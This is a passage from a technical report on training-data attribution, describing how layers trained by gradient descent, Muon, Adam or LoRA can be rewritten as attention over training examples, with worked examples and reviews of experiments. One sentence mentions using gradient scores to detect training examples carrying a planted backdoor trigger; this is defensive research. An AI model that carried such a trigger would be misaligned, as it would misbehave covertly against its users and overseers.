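The two forms give the same total, but they divide it differently between the training examples. (This comparison is also the report's own.) Suppose a batch contains two training inputs, the learning rate is 1, and there is no momentum from earlier steps. The first has the key (1, 1) and the value (1, 0), and the second has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 1). For the test input (1, 0), the contributions are:

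| | First example | Second example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Muon, transforming the values | (0.89, −0.45) | (0, 0) | (0.89, −0.45) |
| Muon, transforming the keys | (0.89, 0) | (0, −0.45) | (0.89, −0.45) |

The second example either has no effect or is solely responsible for the change in the second output, and the layer's arithmetic doesn't determine which. Transforming the values has the practical advantage that the attention weights remain ordinary dot products, so they can be compared with those of a layer trained by plain gradient descent. Each training input then contributes nothing to the output for test inputs at right angles to it. This isn't always true when the keys are transformed. In the last row of the table, the second example contributes to the output for (1, 0), although its key is (0, 1). On either reading, the step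 doesn't change the output for a test input at right angles to every key in M, which Adam doesn't guarantee.

Muon can also give rare examples more weight than plain gradient descent does. Suppose 99 inputs in a batch share one key and one value, and one other input has a key and value perpendicular to theirs, with all keys and values of length one. Plain gradient descent moves the matrix 99 times as far in the shared direction as in the other. Muon moves it equally far in both, so the single example has as much effect as the other 99 together.

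Wang and colleagues argue that this is why Muon learns rare facts better than Adam. They proved that, in a simplified one-layer memory, Muon learns common and rare classes evenly, whereas Adam can learn them very unevenly, depending on how the classes are represented. They then trained a 160-million-parameter language model on web text. After 10,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward matrices and the value and output matrices of attention gave 3.59, nearly the full benefit. Using it only for the query and key matrices gave 3.89. The matrices that gained most are the ones that earlier research identified as storing associations. This fits the explanation, but a comparison of losses can't confirm it.

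Muon's standard implementation uses Adam for the token embeddings and the final output layer, so a complete dual form of a model trained this way needs both the Muon and Adam versions of the formula.

### LoRA

A LoRA adapter adds BAx to the output of a frozen layer, where A maps the input down to a few numbers and B maps them back up. B is a linear layer, so it also has a dual form. Its input is A_t x_t, where A_t is the value of A when the adapter trained on x_t. Its output is added directly to the layer's output, so it receives the same output gradient g_t. Plain gradient descent therefore changes B by e_t (A_t x_t)ᵀ.

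B starts at zero, so the finished B is just the sum of these updates. Writing A_end for the finished A, the adapter's output for a test input q is

B A_end q = Σ_t (A_t x_t · A_end q) e_t

This is again unnormalised attention, with keys A_t x_t, query A_end q and the error signals as values. It is exact even though A changes during training, because each key enters B as it was at the time. There is no initial term. The frozen layer supplies W₀q, and everything the adapter adds comes from the fine-tuning data. (The derivation is the report's own. It leaves out a constant by which most implementations multiply BA.)

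We can check this by hand with the two training inputs from before, (1, 0) with target 1 and (1, 1) with target 0. The learning rate is again 0.5 and W₀ is zero. The adapter has rank one, with A starting at (1, 1) and B at 0.

| Training input | Key A_t x_t | Output before the update | Error signal | B after the update | A after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
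| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0.75, 0.75) |

A doesn't change in the first step, because its gradient passes through B, which is still zero. For q = (2, 1), the query is 0.75 · 2 + 0.75 · 1 = 2.25. The attention weights are 2.25 and 4.5. The contributions are 1.125 and −2.25, which add up to −1.125, the same as B times 2.25.

The keys are much smaller than in the full layer. In GPT-3, a rank of 4 would reduce each key from 12,288 numbers to 4. But the record of a training run shrinks by only about half, because the values keep their full length.

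Compression also makes the attention weights harder to interpret. In the example, (0, 1) is at right angles to the first training input, but A maps both to positive numbers, so the attention weight is 0.75. An adapter normally starts with random numbers in A, and a random projection preserves dot products only roughly. For two unrelated inputs of length one, the typical error is about one over the square root of the rank, or 0.5 at rank 4 and 0.125 at rank 64. Early in training, a low-rank adapter may therefore give a large attention weight to a text that has little to do with the query. Training can make A more selective, but A keeps at most r independent directions of the input, where r is the rank. If A maps a test input to zero, the adapter leaves the frozen layer's output unchanged.

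The fine-tuning data also shapes A. Under plain gradient descent, A accumulates outer products with x_t as the key and B_tᵀ e_t as the value, where B_t is B at step t. The query A_end q therefore depends on the training examples, and expanding it produces terms for pairs of examples, as happened with the query and key matrices of self-attention. The formula has no such terms only because it treats the final A as fixed.

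Most developers train adapters with Adam, which gives B a separate attention weight for each output, as it would in any other layer. Weight decay shrinks A and B but not W₀, so it pulls the layer back towards the pretrained model instead of towards zero, as it would in full fine-tuning.

### Storing the training inputs and changing the attention rule

All of these rules produce a weight matrix of fixed size, and attention is a way of describing that matrix. One could also store the keys and values themselves and retrieve from them with a better rule than the plain dot product. Irie and colleagues suggested softmax, but considered it prohibitive because the network would also have to use its dual form during training. Schlegel and colleagues built such networks in 2026 and found that the choice of values is a problem too.

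Some replacements for the dot product need no new values. One is the radial basis function, a kernel that gives a high weight to keys close to the query and almost none to distant ones. Like the dot product, it compares features of the query and key, but it uses infinitely many. Schlegel and colleagues prove that storing each training input with its usual error signal as its value is still gradient descent, on an infinitely wide weight matrix that never has to be written out.

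This fails for softmax, because a new key takes weight away from all the others. Suppose the layer returns the correct output of 0.8 for some input. The error signal is zero, so the old rule stores a value of zero. If the new key takes 30% of the softmax weight for that input, the output drops to 0.56, so training on an example the layer already got right makes its output worse. A smaller learning rate would not help, since it shrinks the value but not the key's share of the weight.

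One could instead store the layer's current output plus a small correction, so that the new pair leaves this output at 0.8. Schlegel and colleagues show that this still disturbs the outputs for other inputs. If the layer used to return 0.2 for another input, and that input gives the new key 10% of its attention weight, the layer now returns 0.26, a change unrelated to the loss.

Their solution is a weighted softmax. Each stored key has an adjustable weight w_t of its own, which can be as small as necessary:

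output = Σ_t exp(x_t · q / τ) v_t / Σ_t exp(x_t · q / τ) w_t

The temperature τ controls how heavily the layer weights the best matches. Gradient descent on the space of all such functions determines what to store. The value v_t is proportional to −g_t, as before. The weight w_t is proportional to the dot product of the layer's current output with g_t. When this product is positive, shrinking the output would lower the loss, and a larger denominator shrinks it. An example with no error has g_t = 0, so it adds nothing to either sum, which removes the problem with the correct 0.8.

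The weight can also be negative, and the denominator could then approach zero. Schlegel and colleagues set negative weights to zero in most of their experiments. They also dropped a normalising factor and tuned separate learning rates for weights and values, so the method they tested differs somewhat from the one they derived.

The numerator is still a sum of error signals weighted by similarity, so each term corresponds to an individual training input. But all the examples contribute to the denominator, so removing one would change the effect of all the others, much as it would with Adam's divisors.

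### From better attention to better optimizers

Other attention rules can be folded back into an ordinary weight matrix. The mesa-layer, which comes from research on processing long texts, uses the linear map that best fits all the keys and values so far, in the least-squares sense. Schlegel and colleagues applied it to the training inputs of a layer. As the value for each input, they used the layer's output moved one gradient step in the right direction. Solving for the best map gives

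W_t = W_{t−1} + e_t x_tᵀ Φ_t^{−1}, with Φ_t = Σ_{s≤t} x_s x_sᵀ + λI

where λ is a small constant and I the identity matrix. This is exactly FOOF, an optimizer that Frederik Benzing had proposed in 2022 as a simplification of an earlier method.

The attention weight at each step is now x_tᵀ Φ_t^{−1} q. Φ_t is large in directions that many training inputs share, so its inverse shrinks their contribution. Unlike the plain dot product, this weight is much higher when two inputs share something unusual than when they share something common to nearly all inputs.

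### Results and the cost of memory

Schlegel and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, using simple networks that take the image as one long list of pixels. After 50 passes through the data, the growing networks, with either the weighted softmax or the radial basis function, beat ordinary networks trained with plain gradient descent or Adam. Muon did best on CIFAR-10. FOOF did best on CIFAR-100, with 43.2%, and reached 71.3% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the growing networks. Image models built for accuracy exceed 99% on CIFAR-10. The comparison with growing networks somewhat favours the ordinary ones, because nobody has yet derived a version of Adam or Muon for growing networks.

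The growing networks had their clearest advantage when each image appeared only once. In that setting, the weighted softmax reached 59.4% on CIFAR-10 and the radial basis function 58.8%, ahead of every ordinary network, including those trained with Muon and FOOF. Replacing the exponential with a straight-line approximation after training severely reduced the network's accuracy, so its accuracy depended on the sharper attention.

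The only result for a transformer also came from a single training pass. Schlegel and colleagues took a small vision transformer, which treats patches of an image like tokens, and replaced its feed-forward blocks with growing layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.4% to 54.4%. The comparison is reasonably fair because they had tuned the width of the ordinary feed-forward blocks, but the model had only two blocks and one pass is far too little training for it. They have not yet tried growing layers in a language model.

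Memory is the main obstacle. Fifty passes through 50,000 images add 2.5 million entries to each layer. For a layer with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the entries take up 61.5 gigabytes, about 1,600 times as much as the weight matrix they replace. Schlegel and colleagues had to spread them over four processors. A language model would add an entry for every token.

The paper also tested a hybrid that adds an entry only when an input is far enough from every stored key, and otherwise adjusts the existing entries with Adam. In a single pass through CIFAR-10, the hybrid kept most of the accuracy with a small fraction of the entries. But it loses much of the growing network's advantage for tracing outputs back to training data. Once Adam has adjusted a stored key and its value, they are a mixture shaped by many later examples, like the rows of an ordinary weight matrix, rather than one training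 input and its error signal.

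## What recorded training runs show

Irie and colleagues recorded the training of several small networks and were, to their knowledge, the first to study deep networks in their dual form. They trained each network as usual but saved the input to every linear layer at every step as a key. After training, they passed a test example through the network, took the input to each layer as the query, and computed its dot product with every key saved for that layer.

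### Handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network had three linear layers, including two hidden layers of 800 units each, and reached 97% accuracy on the test images. Irie and colleagues trained it by plain gradient descent for 3,000 updates with batches of 128 images. This produced 384,000 keys per layer, or about six for each of the 60,000 training images. At four bytes per number, the keys across all three layers take up about 3.7 gigabytes, roughly 700 times as much as the network's weights.

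For a test image of a 6, the training sixes scored highly in all three layers, but some zeros scored as high or higher. One zero was among the top three matches in several experiments. Irie and colleagues suspect that it overlaps with many other images. A dot product between two images grows with the amount of ink they share, so a thick, round digit can score highly against many different digits. The best matches therefore did not reliably indicate the network's answer, even when that answer was right.

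Totals by class worked better. For each test image, Irie and colleagues added up the attention weights of all the training zeros, all the ones and so on, and checked whether the class with the largest total was also the network's answer. The averages over five training runs were:

| Layer | Network right: total agrees with its answer | Network wrong: total agrees with its answer | Network wrong: total agrees with the true label |
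|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 75% | 50% | 17% |
| Middle layer | 79% | 53% | 18% |
| Output layer | 85% | 60% | 21% |

Guessing would give 10%. The middle columns show that when the network misread a digit, the largest total was about three times as likely to match the network's wrong answer as the true digit.

However, the input layer's keys and queries are raw pixels, which training doesn't change. Its 75% measures how well pixel overlap alone predicts the answer, so the appropriate comparison for the output layer's 85% is 75% and not 10%. The totals are also simpler than they look. Adding up many dot products with q gives the same result as adding up the keys first and taking a single dot product:

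Σ_{t in class c} (x_t · q) = (Σ_{t in class c} x_t) · q

For the upper two layers, ten running totals per layer would therefore have produced the same numbers as the 384,000 saved keys. This shortcut doesn't apply to the input layer, because Irie and colleagues added up absolute values there. The percentages measure how well the digits separate into groups as they pass through the network, but give little information about which individual training images mattered.

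Irie and colleagues also found that the best matches in the upper layers were spread over the whole run, with no clear bias towards recent examples. Key drift might be expected to make recent examples match better, since the network that computed their keys was closer to the finished one. Perhaps 3,000 updates on an easy task are too few for this effect to appear.

### Two datasets in one network

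Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing. Irie and colleagues trained one network on both datasets together for 5,000 updates. The datasets shared ten outputs, so output 9 stood for both the digit 9 and an ankle boot. The network reached 97% accuracy on the digits and 87% on the clothes.

For a test image of an ankle boot, the best matches in the input layer were mostly other boots, although the largest total went to coats, which fill more of the image. In the upper layers, digits appeared among the best matches, and one of the top three in the output layer was a 9. This makes sense because boots and nines have to produce the same output, which is easiest if the network gives them similar vectors. A sandal, which shares its output with the digit 5, also had fives among its best matches, but a dress had no digits among its best matches. The network classified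 the sandal correctly even though the largest total belonged to a different class. Irie and colleagues give this as an example of the limits of looking at attention weights alone.

In another experiment, the network trained on digits for 3,000 updates and then on clothes for 3,000. It reached 85% accuracy on clothes, but its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45% because of the interference described earlier. For example, it classified a clear test image of a 1 as a 3, and output 3 also stood for dresses. In the input layer, the image matched both the training 1s and the dresses, which are also upright shapes. In the output layer, the dresses had the largest total of all twenty groups.

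Irie and colleagues say only that the dresses "may explain" the wrong answer, and a single image and its attention weights can't support much more than that. A stronger test would have been to count how often the model assigned a misread digit to the class whose clothing images had the largest total attention weight.

### Passages retrieved for a language model

Irie and colleagues wanted to analyse a large transformer but lacked the resources, so they used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a state forward. They trained one single-layer LSTM on the words of WikiText-2, about two million words of Wikipedia, and another on the characters of *Aesop's Fables*, about 185,000 of them. The input to each model's linear layer combines the current token's vector with the state left by the preceding text, so each key describes a token in its context.

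The query came from the last token of a short test prompt. Each position in the training text produces a new key on every pass, so Irie and colleagues summed each position's attention weights over all passes and listed the positions with the highest totals.

One of the prompts, from an article about an ironclad warship, ended at the word "principal" in a sentence beginning "Her principal role". The best match was the word "main" in a passage about the battery guns of a Portuguese ironclad. The next two were "secondary" and "primary", again after "Her" and again describing the weapons of warships. A sentence from the article on Nina Simone begins "Her first hit song" and so has much the same structure, but it was not among the top matches. The LSTM's vectors evidently reflect the topic as well as the grammar, at least here. (The researchers picked out the Nina Simone sentence by hand.)

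The character-level matches ranged from sensible to superficial. A prompt about a wolf running off as fast as his legs would carry him retrieved three passages containing "as fast as he could". Another prompt, containing "a little distance", retrieved "a single day", "a single dog" and "a single drop", which follow the same pattern of an article, an adjective and a word starting with d.

Irie and colleagues found all their examples "interesting and intuitive" but gave no score for them. Any search for similar internal vectors would tend to return passages like these, whether or not the passages had much effect on the weights. They did not compare the attention weights with an ordinary search using the finished model, so it's hard to say what the saved keys added.

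### The size of a full record

Irie and colleagues estimated that the keys of one self-attention layer in GPT-3 would take up 14 petabytes. This assumes 300 billion training tokens, with 12,000 numbers per token and four bytes per number. They called this huge but not infeasible, and expected cheaper hardware to make much larger models feasible soon.

The estimate is low for the complete dual form because it covers only the keys, which are the training inputs. A transformer's query, key and value matrices share the same inputs, but each has its own error signals, and together these would add another 43 petabytes per layer. Across GPT-3's 96 layers, the attention inputs alone would take about 1.4 exabytes (1,400 petabytes), and the feed-forward blocks would add more.

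If the training run is exactly repeatable, the keys don't all have to be stored. One can train the model once, compute the test queries with the finished model, and then train it again from the same starting point. During the second run, the program compares each key with the queries and then discards it, storing only summaries such as the best matches and the totals. This method requires a second training run, and testing new queries afterwards requires a third. Exact repetition is also difficult, since parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences can grow over a long run.

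Irie has since returned to the subject with Schlegel and colleagues, whose growing networks keep all their keys and values. They used the stored pairs to improve accuracy but did not examine which pairs contributed to a given output.

### What attention weights leave out

All the results so far use the attention weights and ignore the error signals. But in the earlier two-example calculation, the training input with the higher attention weight contributed less to the output. The effect of ignoring the error signals is easiest to see in the output layer of a classifier, where these signals have a simple form.

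With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a training example raises the output for its correct class by η(1 − p) times the attention weight. Here η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class at the time. The example lowers every other output by η times that output's own probability, again multiplied by the attention weight. Suppose the test image is a 6, the learning rate is 0.01, and three training images match it as follows:

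| Training image | Attention weight | Probability the network gave to "6" | Contribution to the output for "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 6, early in training | 40 | 0.10 | +0.36 |
| A 6, late in training | 40 | 0.99 | +0.004 |
| A 0 | 60 | 0.30 | −0.18 |

The 0 has the highest attention weight, but it lowers the output for 6. The two sixes have equal weights, yet the early one contributes 90 times as much, because the network had already learned to recognise the later six when it came up. A successful training run contains a great many such already-learned examples, and the totals by class include their full attention weights even though they contribute little.

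Irie and colleagues tried to include the error signals by combining each attention weight with the norm, or length, of its error signal, but they saw no consistent trend. They think this is because the norm discards the signs, and the table supports this. The norm would correct for the late 6, whose error signal is tiny, but the 0 would still look like a strong match for the answer 6. Irie and colleagues also point out that researchers who plot the attention inside language models usually ignore the values too.

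That practice has led to a long argument about whether attention explains anything. *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks* (2026) summarizes the two best-known contributions. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights can disagree with gradient-based measures of importance, and that different patterns of weights can produce similar outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for controlled conditions under which attention can still provide a meaningful explanation. Jain and Wallace's first point also applies to training inputs, since a high weight on an error signal near zero contributes almost nothing. Their second applies less well, because a complete record fixes the attention weights, so nobody can substitute a different pattern and still describe the same training run.

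To keep the sign, one has to decide which part of the output to explain. Let u be a direction in the layer's output, for example the one that stands for the answer 6. Each training input then has the score

(x_t · q)(e_t · u)

and the scores add up exactly to the change that training made to the output in that direction. In a hidden layer no single output stands for the answer, but one can use the gradient of the answer with respect to the layer's output on the test input. Apart from the factor −η, the score is then the dot product of two weight gradients, one for the training input and one for the test input. This is because the dot product of two outer products is the product of the separate dot products.

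Signed scores don't perform best on every test, although they make more sense in theory. Nautiyal used gradient scores to look for mislabelled examples and for examples with a planted backdoor, a trigger that makes the model misbehave. On both tasks, the scores did no better than the gradient norm or the plain similarity of internal representations. Examples with the same trigger resemble one another, so similarity may be enough to find them. But without the sign, it seems hard to explain why a model gave one answer instead of another.

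### Reading error signals as words

One can also try to read the error signals in a language model. The usual tool for reading internal vectors is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A transformer's last step compares its final internal vector with an output embedding for each token in the vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from the middle of the network to see which tokens it most resembles. Katz and colleagues applied it to gradients and, as far as they knew, were the first to do so.

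The lens only works on vectors with the right number of dimensions. The output gradients of a feed-forward block's first matrix have about four times too many, so Katz and colleagues read that matrix's inputs (the keys) and the second matrix's output gradients (the values). They projected the output gradient itself, which gradient descent subtracts, so the tokens that an update promotes come out as the *least* probable.

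One of their examples edits GPT2-medium with a single training step. The prompt is "Lionel Messi plays for", the model answers "Barcelona", and the new target is "Paris". These are some of the readings for layer 14 of 24:

| Position in the prompt | First matrix: tokens closest to the input | Second matrix: norm of the output gradient | Second matrix: tokens the update promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
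| Messi | Jr, Junior, Sr | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain |
| plays | football, golf, alongside | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit |
| for | Team, team, a | 0.165 | Paris, Copenhagen |

The last row illustrates the "imprint and shift" account. At "for", the model was already predicting a team, and the update shifts the output towards Paris for similar inputs. In the row for "Messi", the output gradient is just as large as at "for", but the lens returns only fragments of words. Katz and colleagues suggest that changes at the subject of a sentence may alter the information that later tokens pick up through attention, which would not need to resemble the answer.

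Reading a few vectors instead of a whole matrix seems to lose little information. Katz and colleagues also projected each of the 4,096 neurons in this matrix's gradient separately, and they could always trace the resulting tokens to one or two of the prompt's six vectors. Neurons with very small gradients gave odd tokens such as "VIDIA", which the lens also returns for a vector of zeros.

They then checked the pattern on 100 edits in GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. At the last position of the prompt, the new answer was among the least probable tokens in the gradient in all but the first few layers. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the update promoted the new answer. In some examples, the update also pushed the old answer down. When they edited Llama2-7B to say that Eddy Cue works for the BBC, "Apple" was often the most probable token in the gradient.

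Part of this result follows from the loss function. The error signal starts out as a mixture of token embeddings, so we would expect to find "Paris" in the upper layers. The main finding is how far below those layers it remains legible.

The editing test is better evidence, because it used the embedding of the answer in place of the true error signal. Over 1,000 edits to layer 35 of GPT2-xl, this shortcut succeeded on 99.4% of the edited prompts and 42% of paraphrases. Accuracy on related prompts that should have stayed the same fell from 11% to 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer scored 100%, 46% and 6% on the same three measures. ROME also reached 99.4% on the edited prompts, but it succeeded on 72% of paraphrases and left accuracy on the related prompts at 11%. The shortcut is therefore a mediocre editing method, but it closely imitates fine-tuning, including its weak results on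 paraphrases and related prompts.

It is not yet known how well this extends beyond single edits. Katz and colleagues note that fine-tuning normally involves many prompts and steps, and that training from scratch also changes the embeddings.

### Better lenses for the lower layers

The trouble in the early layers comes from the logit lens as much as from the gradients. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, identifies the lens's main limitation as its assumption that internal vectors share a space with the output vocabulary. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier research found that the lens is unreliable in early layers, favours some tokens over others, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

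The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, avoids this assumption. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines it using a matrix J, averaged over many texts, that maps a small change in an earlier internal vector to the resulting change in a late one. A token with output embedding u has the direction Jᵀu in the earlier layer, scaled to length one.

The Jacobian lens should suit error signals well, because backpropagation also multiplies a mixture of output embeddings by transposed derivatives, in its case those for the text in question. The error signal in a lower layer is therefore a mixture of vectors of the form Jᵀu, where J is that text's Jacobian and u is an output embedding, and there is no reason for it to resemble the embeddings themselves. The lens uses an average J instead of the text's own, so how legible lower-layer error signals become would depend on how close the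 two are. Katz and colleagues used only the plain logit lens, partly because researchers had not agreed on a replacement.

The lens takes a moderate amount of compute. For each text, it requires one forward pass and as many backward passes as the vectors have entries, but this is done only once per model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used 300 passages of 128 tokens.

A related line of work analyzes the finished weights without a record of training. In the dual form, the output weights of each feed-forward neuron are their initial values plus a sum of error signals, each multiplied by the neuron's activation at the time. If many of those error signals point towards tokens, a finished neuron's weights should be a mixture of different words. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate such mixtures by searching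 a neuron's weights for directions that give extreme scores to a few tokens and ordinary scores to the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, removing one of these directions selectively disabled the neuron's response to certain inputs or its promotion of a particular concept. The method recovers what a neuron promotes but can't identify the training examples responsible.

### Recording the gradient of every example

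Other researchers have recorded whole training runs of small language models and looked for words in the weight changes. They trained three-layer transformers on WikiText-2 with plain gradient descent and saved the change that each training example made to each weight outside the embeddings. These records took up 882 gigabytes. In their first attempt, they had recorded only the combined changes from batches of 20 examples, and they could see no relation between the text and the changes.

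At each step they kept the 1,000 largest weight changes, which covered about 0.13% of the weights. For each neuron they then collected the examples behind its large changes and looked for words that were unusually common in them. For one neuron in the last layer, "war" was such a word. They tested this connection by comparing the model's predictions with the neuron on and off. The model predicted "war" at 232 places in their sample in at least one of the two conditions, and at 56% of these, switching the neuron off changed the prediction. Comparing the neuron's activations on different words had not revealed any special connection with "war".

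In the quoted passages, switching the neuron off made the model output "war" where it had previously output something else, so the neuron had been suppressing the word. Because the method used the absolute size of the changes, it found the right word but did not show whether the neuron promoted or suppressed it. Irie and colleagues' error norms had the same weakness.

The successes were also limited to the last layer. Of 46 neurons the method flagged, 23 had some link to specific words, and none of those were in the first two layers. Switching off one early neuron changed the predictions of 330 different tokens, only 8 of which the method had picked out. The researchers had no success with attention heads. They settled on their rule for picking words after several other rules had returned only very rare or very common words, so that choice may partly explain the successes.

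Saving complete gradients is wasteful for large matrices. For a square matrix in GPT-3, the gradient for one passage has about 151 million numbers. The keys and output gradients for a 1,000-token passage have about 25 million numbers and contain the same information. They also show which position in the passage each change came from, which the researchers had to guess from word counts.

Nautiyal's recorder compresses each of these keys and output gradients by multiplying it by a small random matrix, which leaves eight numbers per vector in the main tests. It then sums the outer products over all the positions in an example. The dot product of two compressed gradients is still correct on average, so the record can supply signed scores. But eight numbers are far too few to identify which of some 50,000 tokens an error signal promotes, and the sum doesn't keep the positions separate. Reading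 the error signals as words would require storing them at full length, at least for a few chosen layers.

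## Representer points at the last layer

A full training record for a large language model would take up exabytes, and for most existing models nobody kept even a partial one. But the finished model and its training data are sometimes enough to split the last layer's output into contributions from training examples. This requires training to have settled at a point where the loss and a penalty on large weights are in balance. The mathematics goes back to a theorem about kernel methods.

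### The classical theorem

Kernel methods search for a function that fits n training examples while keeping its norm small. The norm measures roughly how sharply the function varies, and penalising it helps to prevent overfitting. The search may cover a space with infinitely many dimensions, but the representer theorem states that the best function still has a simple form:

s(q) = Σ_i c_i k(x_i, q)

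Here k is the kernel and c_i is one number per training example. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved an early version around 1970. Bernhard Schölkopf, Ralf Herbrich and Alex Smola extended it in 2001 to almost any loss, with any penalty that grows with the norm.

The proof splits a candidate function into a combination of the training examples' features and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder adds to the norm without changing any prediction on the training data, and therefore without lowering the loss, so the best function has no remainder.

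The theorem covers only functions in the kernel's space, and it assumes a global minimum, which is difficult if not impossible to find for a deep network. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proved a version for the last layer that avoids both restrictions.

### One weight per training example

Let f_i be the vector that enters the last layer for training example i, as the finished network computes it. The last layer multiplies f_i by W to produce the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Training minimises the average loss plus λ times the sum of the squared weights in W:

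(1/n) Σ_i L_i + λ‖W‖²

At a stationary point, the derivative with respect to W is zero. The loss contributes the usual outer products, and the penalty contributes 2λW:

(1/n) Σ_i g_i f_iᵀ + 2λW = 0

Solving for W gives

W = −(1/2λn) Σ_i g_i f_iᵀ

and for a test input q the logits are

Wq = Σ_i r_i (f_i · q), with r_i = −g_i / (2λn)

Each training example has a global weight r_i, which is the same for every test input, and a feature similarity f_i · q, which is the attention weight described earlier. The global weight is an error signal scaled by 1/(2λn) instead of the learning rate. Yeh and colleagues call an example excitatory for a class if its contribution to that class's logit is positive, and inhibitory if it is negative.

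We can check this with the two training inputs from the earlier sections. A is (1, 0) with target 1, and B is (1, 1) with target 0. With the same squared loss and λ = 0.25, the factor 1/(2λn) is 1 and the minimum is at W = (0.4, −0.2). The outputs are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so the global weights are 0.6 and −0.2. For q = (2, 1), A contributes 2 · 0.6 = 1.2 and B contributes 3 · (−0.2) = −0.6, which add up to 0.6, the same as Wq. Training on B first would not change the result, because this loss has only one minimum.

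### The same formula from the dual form

The formula also follows from the dual form with weight decay. Suppose that the lower layers have stopped changing and that each update uses the whole training set. A step with learning rate η is then

W ← (1 − 2ηλ)W − (η/n) Σ_i g_i f_iᵀ

This is weight decay with γ = 2ηλ. Every example adds an outer product at each step, and every later step shrinks it. If the output gradients are constant too, example i's outer products add up over T steps to g_i f_iᵀ times

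−(η/n) [1 + (1 − γ) + (1 − γ)² + … + (1 − γ)^{T−1}]

The series approaches 1/γ, or 1/(2ηλ). Multiplying by η gives 1/(2λ), so the learning rate cancels and the coefficient becomes −1/(2λn), as in Yeh and colleagues' formula. The initial weights are multiplied by (1 − γ)^T, which approaches zero.

Output gradients are never constant from the start of training, but they only need to stay constant long enough for the decay to remove the contribution of earlier steps. This can take a very long time; with the typical γ = 0.00001 used earlier, the series has reached only 3% of its limit after 3,000 steps. The representer formula would therefore be badly wrong for the last layer of an ordinary fine-tuned model, unless someone first trained that layer to convergence.

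A training record has no such requirement and works for any linear layer at any point in training, with a separate entry for each time the network was trained on an example. Representer points combine each example's entries into one. They need a single pass of the training data through the finished network. Key drift is no longer a problem because the features and output gradients both come from that pass.

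This also determines which of the many possible sets of values to use, since one can compute the output gradients at a stationary point. These values describe the balance at the end of training, but not how the network reached it. If a network fit an image poorly for most of training but well by the end, the image's global weight is close to zero.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that when only the finished model is available, attribution should measure how sensitive the model is to each training example. They do this by training the model further and measuring how it responds.

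### Refitting the last layer

Yeh and colleagues describe two ways to reach a stationary point. Developers can include the penalty in training and then finish training the last layer with a more precise optimizer. For an existing model, they can keep the features and refit the last layer with the penalty to reproduce the model's own probabilities.

In the second case, the loss is the cross-entropy between the old and the new probabilities, so the global weight is

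r_i = (p_old − p_new) / (2λn)

where p_old and p_new are the vectors of class probabilities for example i. The training labels no longer appear in the formula, although they did shape the old probabilities. An example now has a large positive weight for a class if the refitted layer gives that class a much lower probability than the original did.

Yeh and colleagues tried this on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The procedure took less than a minute, and the correlation between the network's actual probabilities and those calculated from the sum was almost 1 on both training and test images. They also give a suitable loss for hidden layers whose negative outputs are set to zero, so the theorem is not strictly limited to the last layer.

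### Early tests

The first test was a search for mislabelled data. Yeh and colleagues took the automobiles and horses from CIFAR-10, flipped 40% of the labels and trained a logistic regression, which reached only 55% accuracy. A simulated user checked the images in order of the global weight for their given label, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. Checking in this order found about as many wrong labels as using influence functions, an older method that estimates how removing an example would change the loss, and led to higher test accuracy. Both methods were better than checking at random.

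However, we can learn little from this result about explaining predictions. For logistic regression, the global weight for an example's own label is (1 − p)/(2λn), where p is the probability the model gives to that label. Sorting by this weight gives the same order as sorting by training loss, and the order doesn't depend on any test image. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, object to such tests in general because they measure an example's influence on itself, which people wouldn't normally use these explanations for. They also note that the evidence for language tasks was only anecdotal.

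On CIFAR-10, influence functions took an average of 267 seconds to score all the training images for one test image, while representer points took 0.1 seconds after a one-time refit of 7 seconds. Influence functions also gave every training image a score of exactly zero for more than 30% of the test images. They depend on the gradient of the test loss, which can vanish when the network is very confident, whereas representer points decompose the logits.

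Yeh and colleagues' most interesting example used a dataset of animal photographs. Their network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. These four images contained antelopes but were labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears with other large objects, and suggested cleaning the dataset or allowing several labels per image. The explanation is plausible, and retraining without the four images would have tested it directly.

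### A support vector machine as the last layer

Under cross-entropy, every training example contributes to every logit, so a model trained on 50,000 examples gives explanations with 50,000 terms, which are hard to read. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that depends on only some of its training examples.

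The machine looks for the smallest weights with which each example's correct class beats every other class by a margin of at least 1. Since this may be impossible, each example can fall short by some amount ξ_i, at a cost:

minimise ½‖W‖² + K Σ_i ξ_i

Dividing Yeh and colleagues' objective by 2λ gives the same form, with K = 1/(2λn) and ξ_i in place of the cross-entropy loss. So the two methods differ mainly in the loss, at least when both use the training labels.

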